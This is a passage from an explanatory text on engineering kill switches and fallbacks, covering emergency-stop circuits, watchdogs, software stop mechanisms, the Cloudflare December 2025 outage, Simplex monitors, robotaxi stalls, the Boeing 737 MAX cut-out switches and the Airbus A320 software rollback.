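Some faults can still make this design fail. If a damaged cable lets the two wires touch, the current bypasses the button, and pressing it does nothing. The power switch's contacts can also weld together, keeping the switch closed when the current stops. Dangerous machines therefore usually have two channels. The button opens two contacts, each in its own circuit with its own power switch. The motor gets power only if both switches are closed, so one welded switch can't keep the machine running.

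Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain the rule behind this. In the two most fault-resistant types of safety circuit, no single fault may disable the safety function. The circuit should also detect a fault by the next time someone needs the function, wherever that is practicable. Without such a check, a machine could run for years on one working channel, and the operator would discover this only when the second one failed. (Hauke and colleagues describe a 2015 edition of the standard for safety circuits. ISO issued a fourth edition in April 2023.)

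Two channels help only if the same fault doesn't disable both. Suppose each channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of order when someone presses the button. If the channels fail independently, both will be out of order once in a million presses. If 2% of the failures in either channel also disable the other, for example because their cables share a duct, both will be out of order about once in 50,000 presses. Hauke and colleagues add that two copies of a program on one computer generally don't count as two channels, since a hardware failure can disable both. Ariane 5 had two computers, but they ran the same software and shut down for the same reason.

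### Why the button latches

An emergency stop button stays in after someone pushes it. Under ISO 13850, the stop must last until someone deliberately releases the button, and until then no start command may affect whatever the button stopped. Suppose a worker is reaching into a press to free a jammed part when a colleague hits the button. If the button sprang back, the automatic cycle could resume with the worker's arm still inside.

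Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. DGUV adds that whoever releases the button must do so where it was pressed, so that they can see whether anyone is still in danger.

A separate restart also gives people time to check the machine's state, since someone may have moved parts by hand while it was stopped. A controller that resumed where it left off would rely on measurements from before the stop, much as Amazon's delayed Enactor relied on an old check of its plan.

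ISO 13850 also requires designers to make the button safe for an operator to press without considering the consequences, so the designers have to work those out beforehand. For example, a magnet that grips a workpiece may need to stay on after the motors stop, and the stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Knight Capital had no such stop on its router, so its staff had to weigh the consequences while the losses grew.

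A stopped machine may still be unsafe to repair. High voltages can remain at the motor's terminals after an emergency stop, so DGUV warns against relying on the stop to isolate electrical equipment.

### Watchdogs and dead-man's controls

A stop button works only if somebody notices a problem and presses it. A watchdog timer stops the machine automatically when an expected signal fails to arrive, much like the circuit that stops it when a wire breaks. The timer counts down from, say, a tenth of a second, and the control program has to reset it after every cycle. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and cuts the power.

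The robot arm moving at 2 metres per second can travel another 0.2 metres during a countdown of a tenth of a second. A shorter countdown reduces that distance but causes more needless stops, because a busy program may be late without being stuck. For example, the cluster manager at the gaming platform mistakenly put overloaded servers to sleep when they missed their heartbeats.

A watchdog's dependability also depends on which part of the program resets its timer. If a background routine does it, the main task can hang without triggering the watchdog. FirstEnergy's alarm program was stuck in an endless loop on a computer that was still running, so a watchdog that checked only the computer would have missed the fault. One that the alarm program had to reset after processing a regular test alarm would have caught it.

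The watchdog should be separate from the computer it monitors, because if the computer fails, a test running on it can fail too. Hauke and colleagues consider it unacceptable, in a circuit that relies on such tests, to build the test equipment purely in software and let that software cut the power by itself.

A watchdog can't detect that a program is doing the wrong thing if the program keeps resetting it on time. Knight's router sent orders quickly throughout its 45 minutes of unwanted trading, and it could have reset a watchdog after each one.

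Dead-man's controls apply the same idea to a person. The simplest is a hold-to-run button, which lets a machine move only while someone presses it. If the person faints or walks away, the machine stops. But a frightened person may clench their hand instead of letting go, so many portable controls have a three-stage switch that lets the machine move only in its middle position. Letting go stops the machine, and squeezing all the way sends a signal equivalent to an emergency stop. DGUV says that a switch with only two stages needs an emergency stop button nearby. The switch must also never start a movement by itself, only permit one that another control starts.

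Software can have a dead-man's control if its permission to act expires. For example, a separate service might give a program permission to make payments for five minutes at a time. If the operator switches off the service, or the program loses contact with it, the payments stop within five minutes. However, everything else then depends on that service. Amazon's leases on its servers had this weakness, and they expired across the fleet when DynamoDB became unreachable.

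### Stopping a program

The obvious way to stop a program is to end its process. This often leaves much of the program's work still going on.

In the earlier example, a program sends 100 wrong $10 refunds a second. Suppose it puts each refund in a queue, and a second program passes 80 a second from the queue to a bank, which pays each one a minute after receiving it. When the operator notices the fault after five minutes, the first program has issued 30,000 refunds.

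| Where the refunds are after five minutes | Value | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| already paid | $192,000 | nothing, though the firm can ask for the money back |
| accepted by the bank but not yet paid | $48,000 | a cancellation that the bank accepts |
| waiting in the queue | $60,000 | emptying or freezing the queue |
| not yet issued | $1,000 more every second | ending the first program |

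If the operator stops only the first program, another $108,000 will leave the firm over the next two and a quarter minutes. A kill switch for this system also has to freeze the queue and send cancellations to the bank. Freezing the queue is better than deleting it because it may contain correct refunds and is evidence of what went wrong.

Some instructions stay in force indefinitely. If somebody switches off a thermostat while its boiler is heating, the boiler may keep heating because it never receives the instruction to stop. Designers can prevent this by giving each instruction an expiry time, so that the boiler shuts down unless it receives a new instruction every few minutes. Without expiry times, the kill switch needs a list of every instruction that could still be in force and a way to cancel each one.

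A process may restart after the operator ends it. If Kubernetes is set to keep ten copies of a program running and the operator ends all ten, the Kubernetes control loop will start ten more. To keep them stopped, the operator has to change the desired number to zero. This setting works like a stop button that latches, and the system should store it so that it survives a restart. Once the operator lifts the stop, the program should wait for a separate command before it starts work.

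The kill switch also has to block new work, usually with a setting that the program reads before it acts. If the program reads the setting once and then sends a batch of 10,000 refunds, a stop that arrives just after the check will not prevent any of them. This is another check-then-act fault. Either the program or the payment system should check the setting before each refund.

Designers must decide what the program does if it can't read the setting. By analogy with the broken wire, it should stop. Stopping is sensible for refunds, which can usually wait an hour, but less so for a service that must keep running, because any fault in the store that holds the setting would shut the service down.

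An operator can stop a program that no longer responds to instructions by revoking its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or digital tokens it presents to other systems. If the bank refuses the program's key, the refunds stop even if nobody can find every copy of the program. Revocation can take time because some services check that a token is genuine and has not expired without contacting the issuer. A token with a one-hour life may therefore keep working for up to an hour after it is revoked. Short-lived tokens reduce this delay. Revoking a key also doesn't cancel instructions that the bank has already accepted.

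All these controls should reach the system by a path that doesn't depend on the system itself. In October 2025, the outage disabled some of the tools Amazon's engineers needed to restore DynamoDB's addresses, so they had to get those tools working first. The same problem arises if operators need to log in through a service that the fault has disabled, or if the stop instruction waits in the same queue as the work it is supposed to stop.

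### One function, one machine or the whole fleet

Each emergency stop button has a span of control, which is ISO 13850's term for the part of the machinery it stops. The default span is the whole machine. Designers may choose a different one if, for example, stopping every linked machine would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, but people must be able to tell what each button covers.

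Software operators need similar choices about how much to stop. They might switch off refunds alone, take one faulty server out of service or halt every server worldwide. A narrow stop disrupts less normal work but requires knowing where the fault is. A broad stop takes less diagnosis, which is why Amazon could stop its DNS automation everywhere before its engineers fully understood the race condition. Operators who have both options can start with a broad stop and then restore the parts they have cleared.

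A broad stop also changes every machine at once, so any fault in the stop reaches all of them.

### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare is an American company that handles web traffic for many sites and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and about 28% of the HTTP traffic it served began to fail. (HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request web pages.) The failure lasted about 25 minutes, and Cloudflare (2025) published an account of it the same day.

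The engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability disclosed that week in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the contents of each request in memory while it looks for attacks, and the engineers were raising the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While gradually releasing this change, they noticed that a tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers, so they decided to switch it off.

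Cloudflare's engineers made this second change through the global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. The same system carries the instructions for the kill switch, which can quickly disable a faulty firewall rule. The engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, and they again followed the established procedure.

Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects some of the traffic, and an action. Typical actions are "block", "log" and "skip". Another action, "execute", makes the firewall run a further set of rules, and the testing tool used it to run test rules. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. On servers with Cloudflare's older proxy software, this happened:

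1. The kill switch told the firewall to skip the "execute" rule, and the firewall correctly skipped it.
2. Because the rule had not run, the firewall never created the object that would have held its results.
3. A later part of the program saw that the rule's action was "execute" and tried to use that object.
4. The object did not exist, so the program failed and the server returned an error page instead of the website.

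The fault had been in the code for many years and did not depend on timing. Programmers had not anticipated a state in which a rule was labeled "execute" but had not executed. Amazon's Enactors had failed in a similar way less than two months earlier, when the record meant for rollback had no plan to point to. In both cases, programmers had provided a recovery feature but had not handled the missing object that could result from using it.

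Only customers who were still on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules lost service. The newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the fault. Cloudflare points out that languages with strict type systems prevent this kind of error because they make programmers handle the possibility that an object is missing. Traffic on the company's network in China was unaffected.

Cloudflare's change went out at 8:47 a.m. UTC and reached the whole network by 8:48. Automatic alerts led to an incident declaration at 8:50. Engineers reversed the change at 9:11, and all traffic was back by 9:12. In the harm model's terms, detection took about three minutes and the stop took one, with 21 minutes between them. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change, but doesn't explain why the reversal took until 9:11. The global configuration system spread the reversal within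 a minute, as it had the original change.

### Limiting the reach of the switch

Cloudflare's kill switch had to be fast because a malfunctioning firewall rule can harm customers everywhere. On 5 December, when no rule was malfunctioning, the engineers used an emergency path to turn off a harmless tool. They took the risk of an immediate worldwide change when they didn't need the speed.

A smaller first step could have prevented most of the loss. Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. If the engineers had applied the switch to 1% of servers first, and everything else had taken just as long, the loss would have been equivalent to losing all traffic for about four seconds. This assumes that the affected customers' traffic was spread evenly across the servers.

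In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a faulty switch would. At Knight's rate of loss, three minutes of watching a few servers would have cost $30 million. An operator could reasonably have two ways to use the switch: a gradual one for routine work and an immediate one, already tested, for emergencies. Even the immediate one could run for a few seconds on each type of server before going further. On 5 December every affected request failed as soon as the change arrived, so an automatic check would probably have caught the fault in that time.

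The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* also attributes the December outage to a worldwide configuration change. Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, when another security measure spread through its entire network. It had begun but not finished work to stop single changes from having such wide effects, and thought this work would have helped in December. Cloudflare later made preventing a repeat a company-wide priority, in a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small".

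Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, defends kill switches in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025). He argues that systems will eventually behave in unexpected ways, and that operators can respond better if they have more ways to change a system while it is running. He notes that Cloudflare's switch had helped in earlier incidents. But he warns that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create failures that nobody foresaw. His warning resembles Perrow's argument about safety devices, though Hochstein does not conclude that operators should do without them.

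I find no conflict between the two halves of his argument.

The switch may be worth having, but it needs the same care as any other code that can reach every server. One outage isn't enough to tell how often such switches do more harm than good, particularly since companies rarely publish accounts of switches that worked.

Hochstein also cautions against reading much into two large outages within a month, because random events cluster. If 12 plane crashes happen at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600. The caution is fair, but these two outages also shared a cause that chance doesn't explain. In both, a change reached the entire network without a gradual release.

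### Testing the switch

Cloudflare's earlier successes with its kill switch were poor evidence of how the switch would behave on 5 December, because none involved an "execute" rule. An operator therefore has to test a kill switch on every kind of thing it can stop and on every software version in service.

The number of combinations to test for a kill switch is often manageable. Cloudflare names four rule actions and two versions of its proxy, which makes eight combinations. Testing the switch on an "execute" rule in the older proxy, with the managed rules in place, would have exposed the fault. These combinations don't cover every state of the system, but there are far fewer of them than there are interleavings. The tests should also cover applying the switch under heavy load and returning to normal afterwards.

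The switch needs repeated testing because the software around it keeps changing. Suppose a change breaks the switch about once every ten years, and nobody notices until the next test. On average, the fault lasts for half the interval between tests. The switch is therefore out of order about 5% of the time with yearly tests, but only about 0.1% with weekly tests.

In machine design, a safety circuit that relies on regular tests instead of a second channel should normally test itself at least 100 times as often as anyone is likely to need it, according to Hauke and colleagues. Under that rule, an operator who expects to use a software kill switch four times a year would have to test it 400 times a year, slightly more than once a day. A program can run those tests automatically on a single server.

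## What should a system do when stopping is itself dangerous?

An emergency stop ends with the power off, which suits a press or a robot arm because neither can hurt anyone once it is still. But an airliner that loses power to its engines and flight controls crashes. A car that loses power on a motorway leaves its passengers in the path of traffic, perhaps without lights. A ventilator breathes for a patient who cannot, so switching it off can kill the patient within minutes.

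An airliner, a car in traffic and a ventilator all have safe states, but part of each system must keep working until it reaches one. The airliner must fly to a runway, and the car must leave the traffic. The ventilator must run on its battery until a nurse can connect another machine or squeeze a breathing bag by hand.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

When one of its parts fails, a fail-safe system enters a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function, at least until it can reach a safe state.

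A system that must keep running needs more spare equipment than one that can safely stop. Suppose a control computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. Two computers that check each other will disagree on about one day in 500. The disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it. A press can stop when this happens, with some loss of production. An aircraft in flight needs a third computer, so that the two that agree can outvote the faulty one. The aircraft then loses its controls only if two computers fail on the same day, or about once in 333,000 days. This assumes that the failures are independent, which was not true of Ariane 5's two identical computers.

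The same machine can need both kinds of design. A car's cruise control can switch itself off after any fault, since the driver can use the pedal, but its brakes have to keep working.

### Failing open, closed or stale

Programs that check or filter things for other programs raise a similar question. When such a program fails, it can let everything through unchecked (fail open), let nothing through (fail closed), or continue with the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale".

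| What has failed | Open | Closed | Last good configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a website's filter against bots (automated visitors) | bots get in | nobody gets in | yesterday's rules still catch most bots |
| the check on who may read medical records | anyone can read them | doctors cannot read them | an employee dismissed this morning can still read them |
| the limit on a trader's orders | orders of any size go out | trading stops | yesterday's limit applies |

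No option in the table is best in every case. After Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025, its engineers chose among the options for each product that is critical to serving customers' traffic. Under the policy they finished in 2026, a program uses the last good configuration if it can. If it can't, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service would be better than none.

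Cloudflare illustrates the policy with its November outage, which began when its bot filter received a data file it could not read. Under the new policy, the filter would reject such a file and keep using the old one. If the old file were missing too, the filter would let all traffic through, because admitting bots does less harm than taking a website offline.

The program that failed in November was written in Rust. Rust's strict type system did not prevent the failure, because a command called "unwrap" lets programmers respond to a possible error by crashing the program. Cloudflare now forbids that command in most of its code.

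Continuing on old data works only if the program can detect that the new data is bad. In Amazon's October 2025 outage, the empty DNS record was a valid answer, so nothing prompted the computers that received it to keep using the old addresses. Similarly, a program that rejects an unreadable file may still accept a readable one with wrong contents. Old data also becomes less reliable with age, so a program that falls back on it should alert someone.

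### The Simplex architecture

A moving machine needs a fallback that can act, and a way to decide when to use it. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a general method for this in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, the architecture combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

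Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated, unverified program sorts a list, and a short program checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow, simple program that has been proven correct sorts the list again. The final answer is always right and usually arrives quickly.

A list can wait for a second attempt, but a machine that has already gone over an edge cannot. For a machine, the check therefore has to come before the action:

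1. The complex controller proposes a command. It may perform very well, but the design does not trust it.
2. A monitor works out the worst state that the machine could be in by the next check if it obeyed.
3. The monitor tests whether the simple controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there. Engineers calculate beforehand which states meet this condition.
4. If the simple controller could recover, the monitor lets the command through.
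5. If not, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the simple controller, which engineers have verified.

The monitor doesn't need to know why the complex controller proposed a bad command, so this method also covers faults that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a warehouse cart is heading for the edge of a loading dock at v = 4 metres per second. Its simple controller can only brake, at b = 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the cart every T = 0.5 seconds, and between checks the complex controller can accelerate at up to a = 2 metres per second squared. The monitor can safely leave the complex controller in charge until the next check only if the distance to the edge, d, satisfies

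d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to the farthest the cart can travel before the next check. The last is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. Here the total is 2 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 8.5 metres.

The table compares three rules for when to switch. In each row, the cart is 10 centimetres short of the switching point at one check, so the monitor lets it continue, and the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can.

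| Switch when the edge is this close | Distance left at the next check | Braking distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.15 m | 6.25 m | stops 8.4 m past the edge |
| 4 m | 1.85 m | 6.25 m | stops 4.4 m past the edge |
| 8.5 m | 6.35 m | 6.25 m | stops 0.1 m before the edge |

A monitor that waits until the cart reaches the limit acts too late. The 4-metre rule also fails, because a cart moving at 4 metres per second needs exactly that distance to stop, and it can speed up before the monitor checks again.

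A cautious monitor will sometimes take control from a complex controller that was about to brake anyway. More frequent checks make this less common. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, it can wait until the edge is about 4.8 metres away before taking over.

The guarantee also holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If a wet floor halves the cart's deceleration, the monitor has to switch at 14.75 metres, and a cart that still switches at 8.5 metres will go over the edge. A false distance reading could also send it over. With Simplex, engineers don't have to trust the complex controller, but they still have to trust the sensors, the monitor and their model of the machine.

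The cart's simple controller can finish by stopping, but an aircraft's has to keep the plane flying. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had an advanced main controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

Simplex differs from the approach discussed earlier, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that dividing a budget among different versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its architecture. He thought it mattered more to have one simple, reliable core that could perform the critical functions.

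Spacecraft have a comparable fallback, called safe mode. A probe that detects a serious fault stops its scientific work, shuts down whatever it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons, which runs on nuclear power instead of solar panels, similarly suspended its observations and waited for instructions on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. NASA traced the problem to a timing flaw in the probe's commands, which made the main computer compress old data while it stored instructions for the flyby. Radio signals took about four and a half hours to reach the probe, and it resumed its scientific work three days after the fault.

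A probe can safely wait while coasting through empty space, but if it stopped braking while entering orbit around a planet, it would fly past. Engineers therefore usually restrict safe mode during such manoeuvres.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car falls between the cart and the aircraft. It can stop almost anywhere, but many of those places are dangerous to stop in.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, if the trip cannot or should not continue, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes or drive back to a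 depot.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objected in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that this definition is too broad. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can reach in the circumstances, any car that can stop will always reach it. A car that could only stop in its lane would count as level 4, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 would disappear.

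Smith proposed separating the condition a car can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. The expected condition depends on the road and the vehicle's mechanical parts, but not on the driving system. In his example, a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But because the wheels still turn and the shoulder is empty, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. If the driveshaft had broken instead, stopping in the lane would have met the expectation.

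### The Cruise robotaxi, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the robotaxi and hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the first collision (Carrier Management, 2024). The car slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

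At that point the car could have stayed where it was. But its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her, according to Fortune (2024).

The woman's body was mostly out of view of the car's laser sensor. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her. It also got the car's position wrong and failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, where there was little to gain from the manoeuvre.

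Cruise described the defect in a recall document for the American road safety regulator. After a collision, its cars either pulled over or stayed still, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases, including a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, a car could pull over when it should have stayed still.

Pulling over is usually the better fallback, and Smith's proposal would make it the expected one unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevented it. A person under the car is surely such an obstacle, but the rule helps only if the car detects her. The choice of fallback relied on the same perception software that had just misread the collision. Sha's method would base the fallback on a simpler rule, for example that the car stays still after any impact with a possible person until a human has checked. This would sometimes block a lane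 needlessly or leave passengers exposed to traffic. These risks matter, but the car can't assess them properly without identifying what it has hit.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

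Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had its cars park or return to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually resumed driving autonomously, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark signals and that ordinary congestion caused some of them.

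The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says instead that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA also says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

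KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times. Suppose all 70 operators are on duty, each answers one request a minute, and each car asks for help after every hour of driving. The operators receive 50 requests a minute and can handle 70. If a power cut makes 829 of the cars ask after every ten minutes of driving instead, requests rise to 119 a minute and a queue forms.

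This queue stops growing once enough cars are standing still, because a waiting car does not send another request. With these numbers, that happens when each request takes about 11 minutes and more than half of the 829 cars are waiting at any moment. Cars in other cities wait 11 minutes too, unless the operators give them priority. The rates are invented, but they show how a fallback that works well for each car can fail for a fleet.

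Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected poor handling of the queue before Waymo described the backlog. He noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing these jams means answering certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. He also argued that a level 4 car should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. A car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3.

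Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake or any other emergency that led hundreds of cars to send a different kind of request at once. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would shorten the queue, but the car also needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as leaving the junction after 30 seconds.

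### Robotaxi stalls in 2026

Another mass stall occurred in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars. The doors could open, but a police officer quoted by GDN Online said some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

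The cause was still under investigation the next day. Each car had reached a stable, stopped condition in the broad sense of J3016, but the passengers on the elevated roads probably would not have considered the risk minimal.

A smaller incident in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 raised doubts about whether a stopped car is "stable". Crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery (SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). A car with a flat battery can't drive away when the road clears and needs a tow truck.

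Regulators have not settled where a car may stop. In April 2026, SAE commented on United Nations rules that would make companies report when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a stop that reduces risk. SAE noted that the rules did not require a report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place was. The rules also did not require a report when a car came into conflict with something on the way there, as the Cruise robotaxi did.

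### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both crews had a switch that could stop the automation responsible, and one crew used it.

The automation, called MCAS, could lower the aircraft's nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It was supposed to act when the nose was too high, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

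Pilots normally adjusted the stabiliser with thumb switches that controlled an electric motor, and MCAS used the same motor. Two cut-out switches between the pilots' seats disconnected the motor, after which the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel connected to it by cables.

| Flight | Cut-out switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | the crew used them | landed safely |
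| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018, same aircraft | the crew did not use them | crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | the crew used them, then apparently reconnected the motor | crashed, 157 dead |

Indonesia's investigators found that the crew of Lion Air 043 had switched the motor off, tried it again, seen the fault return and then flown on with the hand wheel. The crew did not record this in the aircraft's log, so the pilots of flight 610 the next day did not know. Boeing had not described MCAS in its manuals either. The captain of flight 610 countered MCAS with his thumb switches more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less.

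The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the American aviation regulator had sent out instructions after the first crash. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer called for the cut-out about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. The stabiliser did not move when MCAS sent another command, so the switches had worked. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, tilted to push the nose down. The captain asked the first officer to try the hand wheel, and the first officer said it wasn't working.

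The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum speed of 340 knots. The air's force on the stabiliser grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250. The pilots were also pulling back hard to keep the nose up, which added to the load the hand wheel had to overcome.

About two and a half minutes after the cut-out, the flight recorder recorded the electric motor making two short nose-up adjustments, which was possible only if someone had reconnected it. Five seconds after the second adjustment, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

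Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and it criticised the report for neglecting the crew's failure to reduce thrust. The wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But a pilot needs the cut-out switches most when the automation has already put the aircraft in a bad position, which is also when the wheel is hardest to turn. A test of the switches in level flight at moderate speed would therefore not have revealed the problem.

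The switches also disconnected more than they needed to. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands, so the pilots could still use the motor themselves. On the MAX, either switch disconnected the pilots' control of the motor as well. With a narrower switch, the Ethiopian crew could have disabled MCAS and then raised the nose using their thumb switches.

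Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and switch itself off if they disagree. This fail-safe design suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. The new version can act only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Under the revised emergency checklist, pilots slow down if the hand wheel is hard to turn, and both may need to turn it together.

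## How does rollback work, and when does it fail?

Airlines had no safe earlier version of MCAS to return to, so the 737 MAX stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months while Boeing changed the software. When the flight-control computers of another airliner came under suspicion in November 2025, airlines restored a safe earlier version of the software on thousands of aircraft within days.

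### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in clear, smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, says the dive probably began as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and tilt the wings.

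The suspected cause was L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and the European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, keeps its central requirement. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

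Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft might need the change, and fewer than 100 were still waiting for it on 1 December. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, estimates three hours of labour for each of about 550 American aircraft. Technicians could load the old software into newer computers, but some older aircraft needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*.

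Nobody has yet established the cause. Airbus (2025) first warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. But STCE's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian space-weather centre, notes that no solar proton storm was under way that day and describes a cosmic ray as more plausible. A fast particle that hits a memory chip can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. If it changes the first digit of 00000010, the number 2 becomes 130.

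Such particles reach every airliner, so they alone don't explain why L104 was vulnerable. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added functions whose results the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections of its own. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect and restore a damaged copy. Daniels, who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, calls his explanation of the A320 incident a guess. EASA says that the update introduced the weakness, but its July 2026 directive still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

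Airlines could roll back without an explanation of the weakness, because they only needed good reason to think that the older version did not have it. Airbus had told them it did not, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* But aircraft that went back to L103+ lost an improvement, since Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. EASA judged the risk of keeping L104 worse, because an unwanted elevator movement could in the worst case overstress the aircraft's structure.

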